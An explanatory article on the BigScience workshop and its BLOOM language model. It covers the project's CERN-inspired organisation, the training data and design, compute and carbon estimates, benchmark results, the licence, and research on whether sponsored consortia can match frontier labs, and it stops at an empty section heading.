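# BigScience and BLOOM: an open research collaboration modelled on CERN

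## What was BigScience, and what did it take from CERN?

BigScience was an open research workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated from 2021 to 2022. Its participants, most of them volunteers, built BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and released it in July 2022. The founders took inspiration from particle physics, particularly from CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

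A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Strictly, the unit is a token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything earlier:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The parameters (or weights) are the numbers inside the model that determine how likely each token is, and training sets them. CNRS, the French national research organisation, gives a simple account of training in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*: the model predicts the next word of a real sentence, the training program compares the guess with the actual word, and the parameters shift to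 make a better guess likelier. For a model of BLOOM's size, this takes months on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) running at once. Anyone who has the finished parameters can run the model, but everyone else needs the owner's permission to use it.

### The situation after GPT-3

In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt many tasks from a written instruction and a few examples. VentureBeat (2022) reported that OpenAI declined to open-source GPT-3, keeping its parameters from outsiders, and licensed it exclusively to Microsoft. It also reported that Nvidia published code for large models, but only those who could afford the hardware could train them. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), companies kept most large models from the public and trained them mainly on English, with some Chinese and Korean exceptions.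 EleutherAI, an open research collective, was also, according to the paper, the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China before BigScience.

In its founding statement, BigScience also pointed out that even researchers who could query such a model could not see its training data or its checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training. Without those, outsiders cannot work out where an ability or a bias came from. For example, according to CNRS, when a model answers a question correctly, an outsider cannot tell whether it worked out the answer or had already met it in the training text. The founders also objected to the energy companies used to train similar models separately and in private.

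How far BigScience meant to compete is a little unclear. Douwe Kiela, who had just become Hugging Face's head of research, told VentureBeat that competing directly with the giants "is not really feasible". But the same article describes a plan to build a model at least as good as the best ones of the day.

### The grant and the timetable

The idea came out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021, according to *BigScience*, the organisers' own retrospective (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022). Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face, was talking with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the French body that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the CNRS computing centre that runs it. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 GPUs, and they began by asking what a cluster of that size could offer AI research. They soon settled on a language model of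 the order of 100 billion parameters.

According to BigScience's *Short history*, the group applied for 5 million hours of computing time in February 2021. The co-applicants listed in BigScience's *Founding members* are nearly all French academic laboratories, and their reasons for joining varied. One team worked on detecting fake news, while another, in Dijon, wanted better language models to explain how human brains respond to language. CNRS and GENCI awarded the time, which Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) values at an estimated €3 million. The grant consisted only of computing time, with no money for salaries or anything else.

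Once more than 200 people had joined, the organisers needed a structure. They chose a research workshop, a format that academics know and that requires little paperwork, and planned for it to last one year. The launch event took place in May 2021 and the closing workshop on 27 May 2022, at a computational linguistics conference in Dublin. BLOOM was then still in its final training run, which had started in March and ended on 6 July.

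### How the work ran

The workshop divided its labour among working groups. Ten had been proposed by the launch, and the number grew to 30 because any participant could propose another. Some dealt with the model's architecture, training data, engineering and evaluation. Others dealt with privacy, the project's carbon footprint, biomedical text or the proving of mathematical theorems. The legal scholars ran a week-long hackathon in which 30 of them compared the law on language models across countries.

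Each group had one or more chairs. In its guide to the working groups, BigScience asked them to deliver a bare-bones version of their task themselves if nobody else turned up. For the data groups, that meant falling back on Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web. This was a sensible precaution because the project could not compel anyone to work. In the same guide, BigScience kept some central control by letting Wolf ask chairs to step down if they did too little, and it warned candidates to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness" in the selection.

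Formally, BigScience made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group was supposed to address every concern from people who were directly affected or knew the subject. Members held most discussions in writing, on Hugging Face's Slack, on the code-hosting site GitHub and in shared documents that all participants could read, and all the chairs had a call every two weeks. Writing suited members in many time zones, but the organisers found they still needed live meetings for anything delicate.

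BigScience's *Organization* describes two advisory bodies above the groups. The scientific steering committee consisted of every participant, about 260 people at the time, and its advice was not binding. The public infrastructure committee represented the people responsible for Jean Zay and held the only formal veto in the structure. By a two-thirds vote, it could block any decision about how the project used the machine or what data passed through it.

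Participants also wrote an ethical charter. The published version treats inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as values in their own right, and interdisciplinarity, multilingualism and the like as means to them, which the community could replace later. The drafters did not rank the values. They appealed to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different commitments can coexist without one overriding the rest, and any member had a right to object. The organisers struggled to get people to take part, and engagement picked up only once a first draft existed. They settled the final text by questionnaire, which lost some nuance but reached members who had no time for debates on ethics. The charter covers harmful uses of the model only briefly and leaves them to the licence.

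Two Hugging Face employees helped coordinate BigScience as technical programme managers, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues write that planning would have been even harder without them.

### How many people took part

Published counts of BigScience's participants differ. In its July 2022 announcement, Hugging Face gave a figure of over 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries and 250 institutions. Akiki and colleagues later counted over 1,200 people who had registered and received access to the communication channels, and 365 whose contribution to a released artifact they could trace. The 308 contributors whose locations they mapped lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States.

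These numbers can all be true because they measure different things. Everyone who joined became an "advisor" by default, which meant reading a newsletter every two weeks and commenting if they wished. 365 is the better count of who did the work. It is about three in ten of those who signed up, and may be somewhat low because helping a group reach a decision isn't recorded in a dataset or a code repository.

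Participants' views of the project are much less certain. Only 24 people, about one in fifty registered members, answered the closing survey, and they probably liked the project more than most. Most of the 24 had joined without pay. They rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower, and latecomers found the number of channels bewildering. Most had a background in computer science and worked mainly with other computer scientists, although the project aimed to be interdisciplinary. Almost 70% would have joined a follow-up. The changes they most wanted were more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier.

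### The comparison with CERN

Hugging Face drew the analogy with CERN early. In slides from June 2021, Tunstall (2021) cited the LHC's 10,000 researchers, 100 countries and 2,800 papers, and asked whether it was time to build similar collaborations in AI.

"CERN" commonly refers to two different things. One is the laboratory itself, an intergovernmental organisation established by treaty. Twelve states signed the treaty in 1953, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members. They govern through a Council in which each has one vote, and they pay according to national income. CERN's *2026 annual contributions* puts the total for 2026 at about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, including about 160 million from France. CERN spends this money mainly on building and running accelerators.

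CERN also hosts experiment collaborations, the best known being ATLAS and CMS. These are groups of universities and institutes that build and operate the detectors and analyse the data. CERN covers only part of their costs, and funding agencies in the participating countries pay the rest. The ATLAS Collaboration's *The Collaboration* lists over 5,500 members, 3,000 scientific authors, more than 170 institutions and 40 countries for ATLAS.

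BigScience resembled the collaborations that run experiments at CERN, though more closely in some respects than in others. GENCI and IDRIS filled the role that CERN plays as host. BigScience had almost nothing in common with the laboratory itself.

**Legal basis.** The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives CERN legal personality in every member state. Each experiment is based on a memorandum of understanding between CERN and the participating institutes or their funding agencies. Under CERN's (2008) general conditions for experiments, this memorandum is not legally binding and a collaboration may organise itself as it likes, which resembles BigScience. But the general conditions are binding and include rules on insurance, safety, intellectual property and arbitration. The parties to them are institutions, whereas BigScience was an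 informal arrangement among individuals who shared a charter and a code of conduct.

**Funding and staff.** CERN employed 3,558 staff and fellows in 2023 (CERN, 2023). Other institutes pay most of the people who work on its experiments, and each institute must keep its team members employed and on salary for as long as they are associated with CERN. This is probably the largest difference between BigScience and its model. Many BigScience participants had employers, but unlike the employer of a physicist on ATLAS, those employers had not committed their employees' time to the project. The closest BigScience had to a permanent staff was the group of people Hugging Face assigned to it.

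The analogy with CERN holds best for the shared machine. CERN gives approved experiments particle beams, floor space and central computing free of charge, within the limits of its schedules, and IDRIS gave BigScience computing hours on much the same terms. Both also kept a say in how researchers used the equipment. But CERN's member states pool money to build accelerators, whereas BigScience pooled labour and used Jean Zay, an existing national supercomputer that serves over a thousand other research projects.

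BigScience lasted about a year and a half, from the first grant request to the release of BLOOM. ATLAS took shape in 1992, when two rival proposals merged (Wells, 2024, *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments*), and its members are now upgrading the detector for a phase of the LHC that the ATLAS Collaboration expects to begin in 2030. Planning over decades gives ATLAS time for peer-reviewed design reports and for electing a spokesperson every two years. BigScience had time for neither, and its general chair was Wolf, one of the three people who had thought of it.

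Physicists publish an experiment's results under the name of the whole collaboration. BigScience copied this almost exactly, naming the "BigScience Workshop" as the author of the BLOOM paper. The paper then lists 35 major contributors and then hundreds of others, sorted by working group, so readers can still see roughly who did what.

### What the organisers would have done differently

Akiki and colleagues report that the organisers discussed more than once whether to set up a legal entity that could raise funds and hire people. They stayed informal, largely because founding one would have taken too long. Researchers in industry could therefore join without asking their management to approve membership of a formal consortium, although the lack of an entity made joining harder at companies with influential legal departments. Without an entity, BigScience could not pay anyone and had no budget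 for expenses such as data licence fees. People contributed because they believed in the work or hoped it would lead to a publication or a job, and they did so when their other deadlines allowed.

Working by consensus also caused problems because the computing time was scheduled for fixed dates. Ideally, the data groups would have agreed on governance, chosen sources, prepared the texts and analysed them, in that order. But the training corpus had to be ready for the project's slot on Jean Zay, so they did much of this in parallel, "with more or less success" in the organisers' words. When the bottom-up process could not produce a decision in time, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have accomplished what it did without that staff.

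Three of the seven people who wrote that paper worked for Hugging Face, so one might discount its compliment to the company. But Claire Gardent, a CNRS researcher on the steering committee, said much the same in CNRS News' *Bigscience* (2022), that the company completed a significant part of the engineering. An experiment at CERN can call on a host laboratory with thousands of employees, while BigScience had the voluntary help of a start-up.

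The organisers also concede that building a multilingual model alone would have needed far fewer people. Some of the modelling groups and the engineering group could have done it, with enough people to filter OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. The headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people it takes to train a model like BLOOM. The organisers argue that the smaller effort would not have met their goals of responsibility and inclusivity. Le Scao and colleagues note that most of the 30 groups worked on tasks directly linked to BLOOM, but the organisers also left participants free to pursue their own research. Some of that research never fed into the model, such as the work on historical texts, which became a separate project.

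## How was BLOOM built, and how well did it work?

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, its own 1.61-terabyte collection of text from 498 sources in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

### The data

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants chose and documented the sources for about 62% of ROOTS. They held hackathons with communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and Machine Learning Tokyo. Speakers of each language added entries to a shared catalogue, which reached 252 sources. Other participants named 456 websites, mainly to make the text in the largest languages more geographically diverse. BigScience took these sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive rather than crawling the sites itself.

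The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. The catalogue alone was too small for the available computing time. The organisers also worried that a model trained without web text would be hard to compare with earlier ones, which relied on it heavily.

Fluent speakers of each language set the filters for its text. BigScience's only test of good text was whether people had written it for other people, whereas developers usually define it as whatever raises a model's scores. The filters therefore removed spam, menus and text written for search engines, but didn't judge content or grammar. A bug also restricted the GitHub code to files under GPL licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms.

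The choice of languages depended on who took part. BigScience began with eight of the world's most spoken languages, then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. This probably explains why ROOTS includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese.

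The training data is less varied than the count of 46 languages suggests. Le Scao and colleagues report in the BLOOM paper that English makes up 30% of the bytes, simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. Eleven languages and the computer code account for about 98%. The 21 Niger-Congo languages together make up about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.03%, and more than half of that is Swahili. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, which is less text than a short novel.

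BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text. But it could redistribute only 223 of the 498 sources, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners. Researchers could apply for access to the rest. Outsiders can therefore inspect BLOOM's training data far better than GPT-3's, but they can't simply download all of it and repeat the training.

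### The design

BigScience had 416 A100 GPUs to itself for 18 weeks, including 32 spares. This was enough to train the full model once, so the designers tested their ideas on small models first. For *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), Le Scao, Wang and colleagues trained a series of models with 1.3 billion parameters, changing one feature at a time, and compared their average scores on 27 English tasks, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

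A model trained on the Pile, which mixes web text with curated sources, scored 42.8% on a set of English tasks, against 41.7% for one trained on the English part of OSCAR. This result supported the effort that went into the data. A model trained on 13 languages from OSCAR scored only 38.6% on the same tasks, which suggested that multilingual training could reduce performance in English.

BLOOM is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It has only a decoder, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. Some transformers also have an encoder, which reads the whole input before the decoder writes the output. In BigScience's experiments, decoder-only models did best on tasks they had no specific training for.

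Transformers use a mechanism called attention. To predict the next token, the model scores each earlier token for relevance and draws most on those with high scores. The scores take no direct account of word order, so developers usually attach a code for its position to each token. BLOOM uses a method called ALiBi, which instead lowers each score in proportion to distance:

score(i, j) = relevance(i, j) − m × (i − j)

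Here i is the current position, j is an earlier one and m is a fixed slope. Each layer of BLOOM has 112 attention heads that do this scoring separately, with slopes from about 0.95 down to 0.004. A steep slope makes a head give most weight to the last few words, while a shallow one lets it use much more of the text. In the small-scale tests, ALiBi scored 43.7%, compared with 41.7% for learned position codes and 41.2% for no position information.

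A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often breaks words in other languages into many fragments if it was built for English, which makes those languages harder to model. BigScience gave BLOOM's tokenizer a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens and aimed for at most 10% more tokens per word than a tokenizer built for each language would produce. Le Scao and colleagues report results for six languages, and the tokenizer missed the target only for Arabic, at 13%.

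Some problems appeared only in larger models. When the team tried training a model with 104 billion parameters on older V100 GPUs, its error repeatedly shot up and never recovered. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint usually only delayed the failure. Le Scao and colleagues suspect the cause was the float16 number format, in which values above 65,504 overflow. The A100s supported bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range at lower precision. BLOOM trained stably in bfloat16, with the most sensitive calculations in 32 bits.

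Because of the failed runs, the team kept an extra normalisation step after BLOOM's first layer as a precaution. They had added it to stabilise the 104-billion-parameter model. In small-scale tests, the step had lowered scores by about 1.2 percentage points. Le Scao and colleagues concede that bfloat16 may have made it unnecessary.

### The training run

BLOOM's parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an A100 holds 80. Training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. The engineers therefore combined three ways of dividing the work over 384 GPUs:

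- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text and synchronises them after every step.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different GPUs.
- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a single layer across GPUs.

Training took about 118 days and 1,082,990 GPU-hours, and went much more smoothly than it had for the 104-billion-parameter model. One or two GPUs failed in a typical week, but spare machines took over automatically, and the system saved a checkpoint every three hours. The worst interruptions, from a software deadlock and full disks, lasted five to ten hours. The error spiked once but soon recovered.

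### Was BLOOM the right size?

A common estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when training corrects it. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, which gives:

6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

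Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and BLOOM used about 23% more. Averaged over its GPU-hours, BLOOM's total works out at 99 trillion operations per second per GPU, about a third of the A100's theoretical peak and almost exactly the 100 trillion that the designers had assumed.

BLOOM had about two training tokens per parameter. While it was training, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published new scaling laws, known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. These imply that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², and therefore:

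N = √(3.9 × 10²³ ÷ 120) ≈ 57 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens

By this rule, BLOOM was about three times too large and trained on a third of the text it should have had. The design study by Le Scao and colleagues gives similar but rounder figures for the ideal model, 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

This mistake was costly but understandable. Under the scaling laws BigScience had used, the best model would have been even larger, with 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion training tokens. The designers insisted on at least 300 billion tokens so that the smaller languages would get enough training, which happened to bring BLOOM closer to the new rule. They also had too little text to follow that rule fully. ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, so training on 1.1 trillion would have meant going through it more than three times. In response, they added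 only 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

The extra size also makes BLOOM expensive to use. In one trial deployment it occupied 16 GPUs, and about three quarters of the electricity was used to keep the model in memory, whether or not anyone sent a request.

### Energy and carbon

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimate in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* that the electricity used to train BLOOM emitted about 25 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. They multiplied the GPU-hours by the GPUs' rated power of 400 watts to get 433 megawatt-hours, then multiplied that by the carbon intensity of the French grid. Meta's similarly sized OPT-175B used less electricity (324 megawatt-hours) but emitted 70 tonnes. BLOOM's small footprint is therefore mostly due to French nuclear power.

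The BLOOM paper puts the wider total at 81 tonnes, while Luccioni and colleagues put it at 50.5. Both include about 11 tonnes for manufacturing the hardware and 25 for the electricity used in training. They differ on the electricity that the machines and the building use regardless of any computation, for which the BLOOM paper gives 45 tonnes and Luccioni and colleagues give 14.6.

The lower figure looks more reliable because Luccioni and colleagues measured this overhead on Jean Zay and published the breakdown. It may still be a little high, since they probably counted some electricity twice. A GPU's rated power already includes what it uses when idle. Their two electricity figures add up to 39 tonnes, but the total draw of 200 kilowatts they measured during training would produce about 32 tonnes over the whole run.

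Estimates made without such measurements can be much less accurate. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) describes a general method for estimating footprints that gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, because of its assumptions about the training location and the source of electricity.

Luccioni and colleagues estimate the carbon footprint of all BigScience's computing at about 124 tonnes, only part of which came from the final training run. Experiments with 104-billion-parameter models alone used 267 megawatt-hours, over 60% as much as training BLOOM itself.

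### How well did it perform?

BigScience and others compared BLOOM with models from 2022 or earlier, so the results are now of historical interest. In English, BLOOM performed respectably but not as well as the best of those models.

On part of SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, BLOOM generally trailed OPT-175B when the models were given only an instruction. With one worked example, it beat OPT on four tasks and matched it on the others. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that multilingual training did not hold BLOOM back in English. That conclusion seems too strong. Both models' average scores were close to chance on most of the tasks, so the tests could hardly have detected a handicap. The designers had also found in their own small-scale experiment that multilingual training made English performance worse.

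HELM, a broader English benchmark from Stanford, gave the models five examples per task. BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and J1-Grande, a model about a tenth of BLOOM's size. OPT-175B and newer models, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, did better. BLOOM was among the best on fairness, but its output was slightly more toxic than average. On HumanEval, a programming test, BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on the first attempt, while OpenAI's Codex, a programming model with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8%.

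Translation was a fairer test of what BigScience had set out to build. The usual measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human one. From English into French, BLOOM scored 34.2 when given one example, while M2M-100, a specialist translation model, scored 43.8. BLOOM's score ranged from 27.8 to 36.4 across four wordings of the request. It often kept writing after it had finished the translation, or answered in the wrong language.

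On Flores-101, a test that covers many more languages, BLOOM often beat a smaller, 615-million-parameter version of M2M-100. These scores use a variant of BLEU and aren't comparable with those above.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 (615M) |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
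| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba to Swahili | 0.9 | 1.9 |

BLOOM failed almost completely at translating between Swahili and Yoruba. Le Scao and colleagues attribute this to scarce data, with fewer than 50,000 tokens in each language. But their own table lists 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 of Yoruba, which must amount to millions of tokens. Yoruba seems to be the main problem, since BLOOM translated Swahili into English well but did badly with Yoruba in every pairing tested. M2M-100 had the same trouble. Galician isn't in ROOTS, but BLOOM still scored 37.5 translating it into Catalan, probably because Galician resembles Portuguese. Having a large related language in the data may have helped a small language more than being in the data itself.

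BigScience then trained BLOOM further on tasks written out as instructions, using 83 datasets that covered 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, and called the result BLOOMZ. Without examples in the prompt, the original BLOOM had scored close to chance on multilingual tests of inference and sentence completion. BLOOMZ did much better on tasks of these kinds that it had not trained on. The extra training used 13 billion tokens, less than 4% of the original amount, and the gains levelled off after between one and six billion. BLOOMZ did not improve at programming, and its first-attempt score on HumanEval fell to 12.1%.

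### The licence

Anyone can download BLOOM's parameters for free, but their Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) places 13 restrictions on use. The prohibited uses include giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. BigScience based the restrictions on its ethical charter and the limitations it had documented in the model. The licence also covers models derived from BLOOM, whether by training it further or by training a new model on its outputs. The source code has a separate, ordinary open-source licence, Apache 2.0.

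The main objection is that a model with such terms is not open source. This is correct under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition, which does not allow a licence to restrict the fields in which people use a program. Le Scao and colleagues instead call BLOOM "open-access" and describe the licence as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use. The restrictions give BigScience legal grounds to object to misuse, but can't physically stop anyone who has downloaded the parameters from misusing them. Law-abiding users bear most of the burden, because they have to work out whether an application falls under one of the 13 clauses.

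## Could such a collaboration match the frontier labs?

With enough donated computing power, a collaboration like BigScience can probably match a model that a frontier lab built two or three years earlier. It is much less likely to match the best models of its own time.

The most detailed early evidence is in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Ben Cottier, then a fellow there, spent about 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022. Cottier wrote case studies of nine language models and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large models.

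BLOOM was one of the nine cases. The study examines diffusion, the spread of models, code, data and know-how from one developer to others, which Cottier thought risky and wanted to limit. It therefore doesn't assess BigScience as a whole, and it barely covers the project's other aims, such as including more languages.

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every prediction and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. BLOOM took almost four times that much. Two of the nine cases, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, fall below that minimum.

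### What it took to build a GPT-3-like model

Cottier found 13 GPT-3-like models that developers had announced by September 2022, including GPT-3 itself. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from either a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or such a company working with universities, state bodies or both. No university, independent group, very small company or state laboratory was known to have built one alone.

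BLOOM fits this pattern, since Hugging Face had reportedly raised $40 million in 2021 and French state bodies supplied the computing. The Chinese cases are similar. The government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory provided computing for a model by Baidu. Cottier inferred that states preferred to sponsor existing teams, perhaps because governments find it hard to hire AI engineers, but couldn't rule out secret state projects.

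Compute was the main barrier. The table gives Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate it, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

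Most of the fall in cost came from better GPUs. Cottier estimated that an average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. That ratio understates how much people mattered, because few engineers had trained models of this size and money alone didn't produce more of them. Cottier ranked expertise as the second barrier. One researcher told Cottier that universities struggle to hire engineers for this work and that the work doesn't suit PhD students' incentives.

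A team can make up for inexperience with a larger compute budget, within limits. Cottier's model of this trade-off comes to:

budget = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Q is the number of operations in the final run and P is the list price of an operation on rented GPUs running at full speed. For GPT-3's training compute on 2022 hardware, Q × P is about $0.82 million. The other three terms depend on the team:

- K is total compute divided by the compute for the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt.
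- D is the fraction of the list price that the team actually pays.
- U is the share of the GPUs' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

A top lab with its own hardware might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a cost of about $1 million. A less experienced team renting its GPUs might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, which gives $8.6 million. Cottier's headline estimates are more cautious. They suggest that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million, while about four people with two years' combined experience of training billion-parameter models could have done it with $10 million.

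BigScience's GPU utilization (U) was about a third, close to the less experienced team's, but BigScience did not have to raise the money for computing. At $2.93 per GPU-hour, the Google Cloud price that Cottier used, BLOOM's final training run alone would have cost about $3.2 million.

It's less clear where BigScience got its expertise. Cottier credits the "crowd-sourcing of talent" in one place, but concludes in another that most of the contribution came from Hugging Face and the French agencies. The second account seems more accurate for the training run itself. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who seems to have been the lead contributor to BLOOM's development, told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on modelling but probably only three on engineering.

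### Why Cottier expected sponsored developers to lag

Cottier considered compute sponsorship the most important help for developers with less money. The cloud company CoreWeave wanted someone to test its hardware, so it lent EleutherAI the GPUs to train GPT-NeoX-20B at no charge. BigScience had a grant of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Both projects also built on Megatron-LM, free training software from Nvidia, which saved them engineering work but not much compute.

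Cottier's best guess was that BLOOM was 2 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3 on average, with a 90% interval of 1 to 10 points. Cottier estimated this indirectly, by comparing each model with OPT-175B. BLOOM and OPT-175B both averaged about 47% on the tasks BigScience ran on both, and OPT-175B trailed GPT-3 by about 2 points on a different set of tasks.

BLOOM came out about 26 months after GPT-3. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Google had announced PaLM, which Cottier considered much better than GPT-3, three months before BLOOM's release. Sponsorship in the West had therefore only helped smaller developers reach the level the leading labs had reached in 2020.

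Cottier expected this to continue because developers who need sponsors have fewer resources to begin with, while the leaders can pay for their own compute and reinvest what their models earn.

The one exception was that a government could give a university or start-up most of what it needed to play a much larger role, even if the government had no AI talent of its own. Cottier thought this was most likely in China, and gave only a 10% chance that a Western state agency would, within five years, give an academic group at least $10 million to train a large language model.

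### The cost of running the finished model

Building BLOOM was far harder than using it. Cottier estimated that one rented server with eight A100 GPUs could run the model for $240 a day and produce about 150 million English words daily. Generating the same number of words with GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service would have cost about $4,000.

Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people in the world had the skills to set this up, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. Cottier scaled the number of computer science graduates in the American workforce up to the world's population, kept the top 1%, and assumed that 1% of those knew enough machine learning. One reader objected that the estimate was far too low, because they had got a model with 120 billion parameters running in about five hours for $10.

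Cottier also estimated that even the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost only about 20% as much as developing it. In February 2023 Cottier withdrew this claim for the most commercially successful models, after seeing better evidence that companies use much more compute to run them than to train them. Google, for example, had reported using about three fifths of its machine learning energy to run models.

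The correction matters less for a consortium than for a company, because BigScience could publish BLOOM's parameters and leave most users to pay for their own GPUs. Cottier still regarded training as the greater obstacle, since a developer has to pay for nearly all of it up front, whereas deployment can start small and grow. But a consortium that releases its model for free gives up the revenue that companies use to pay for their next model.

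### How far to trust the study

Cottier acknowledges that the conclusions rest on a few cases from one area of AI and many of the numbers are very uncertain. The ratio of compute to salary costs, for example, has a 90% interval of 3 to 81. In the accompanying database, Cottier warns that the data are incomplete and the sources not necessarily the best available. The ranking of barriers seems more reliable than any individual figure, because compute comes first even at the low end of that interval.

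The comparison with GPT-3 has held up worst. Cottier had counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because it fell just within a 2% threshold, which Cottier admits was somewhat arbitrary. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Cottier later wrote that a fresh study probably wouldn't have counted OPT-175B as a replication. If so, nobody in the study had openly replicated GPT-3 after two years, and "2 percentage points worse" understates the gap between BLOOM and GPT-3.

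EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at a 20-billion-parameter model, which Cottier attributes to a shortage of GPUs. One counterargument is that the group stopped there partly by choice, which would make its failure weaker evidence that a lack of compute holds independent groups back. However, Sid Black, the model's main developer, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs. Black later put the chance that it had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier thought this overconfident, but gave the group more than a 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 with enough compute from the start.

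Another reader pointed out that image generators had spread much faster, with small developers soon matching OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, a well-known rival, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used newer GPUs. By a rough calculation, that made it about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. This arguably strengthens the case that compute was the main barrier.

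### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so one might expect consortia to catch up eventually. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not. They express a model's performance p as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Either improvement also raises the performance that a given amount of spending buys, which they call the performance effect. Rich developers benefit from the performance effect as much as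 poor ones.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million, a consortium spends $5 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. The consortium can now train a model that would previously have cost $50 million, but the lab can train one that would have cost $1 billion, so the lab still has 20 times as much effective compute.

The access effect can be large. Cottier worked out an example from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict a model's error L from its parameters N and training tokens D:

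L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has an error of about 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion training tokens would have about the same error and need a third of the compute. Cottier estimated that the final training run for this smaller model would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own hardware, or $960,000 on rented GPUs. He thought that by late 2022 a group like EleutherAI could probably have matched GPT-3 if it had collected enough text.

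Pilz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and name several conditions that change the result. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, the leaders cannot improve further and the others catch up. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, others get the model without paying to train it. Other conditions favour the leaders, who have increased their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries secret.

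### The gap in 2025 and 2026

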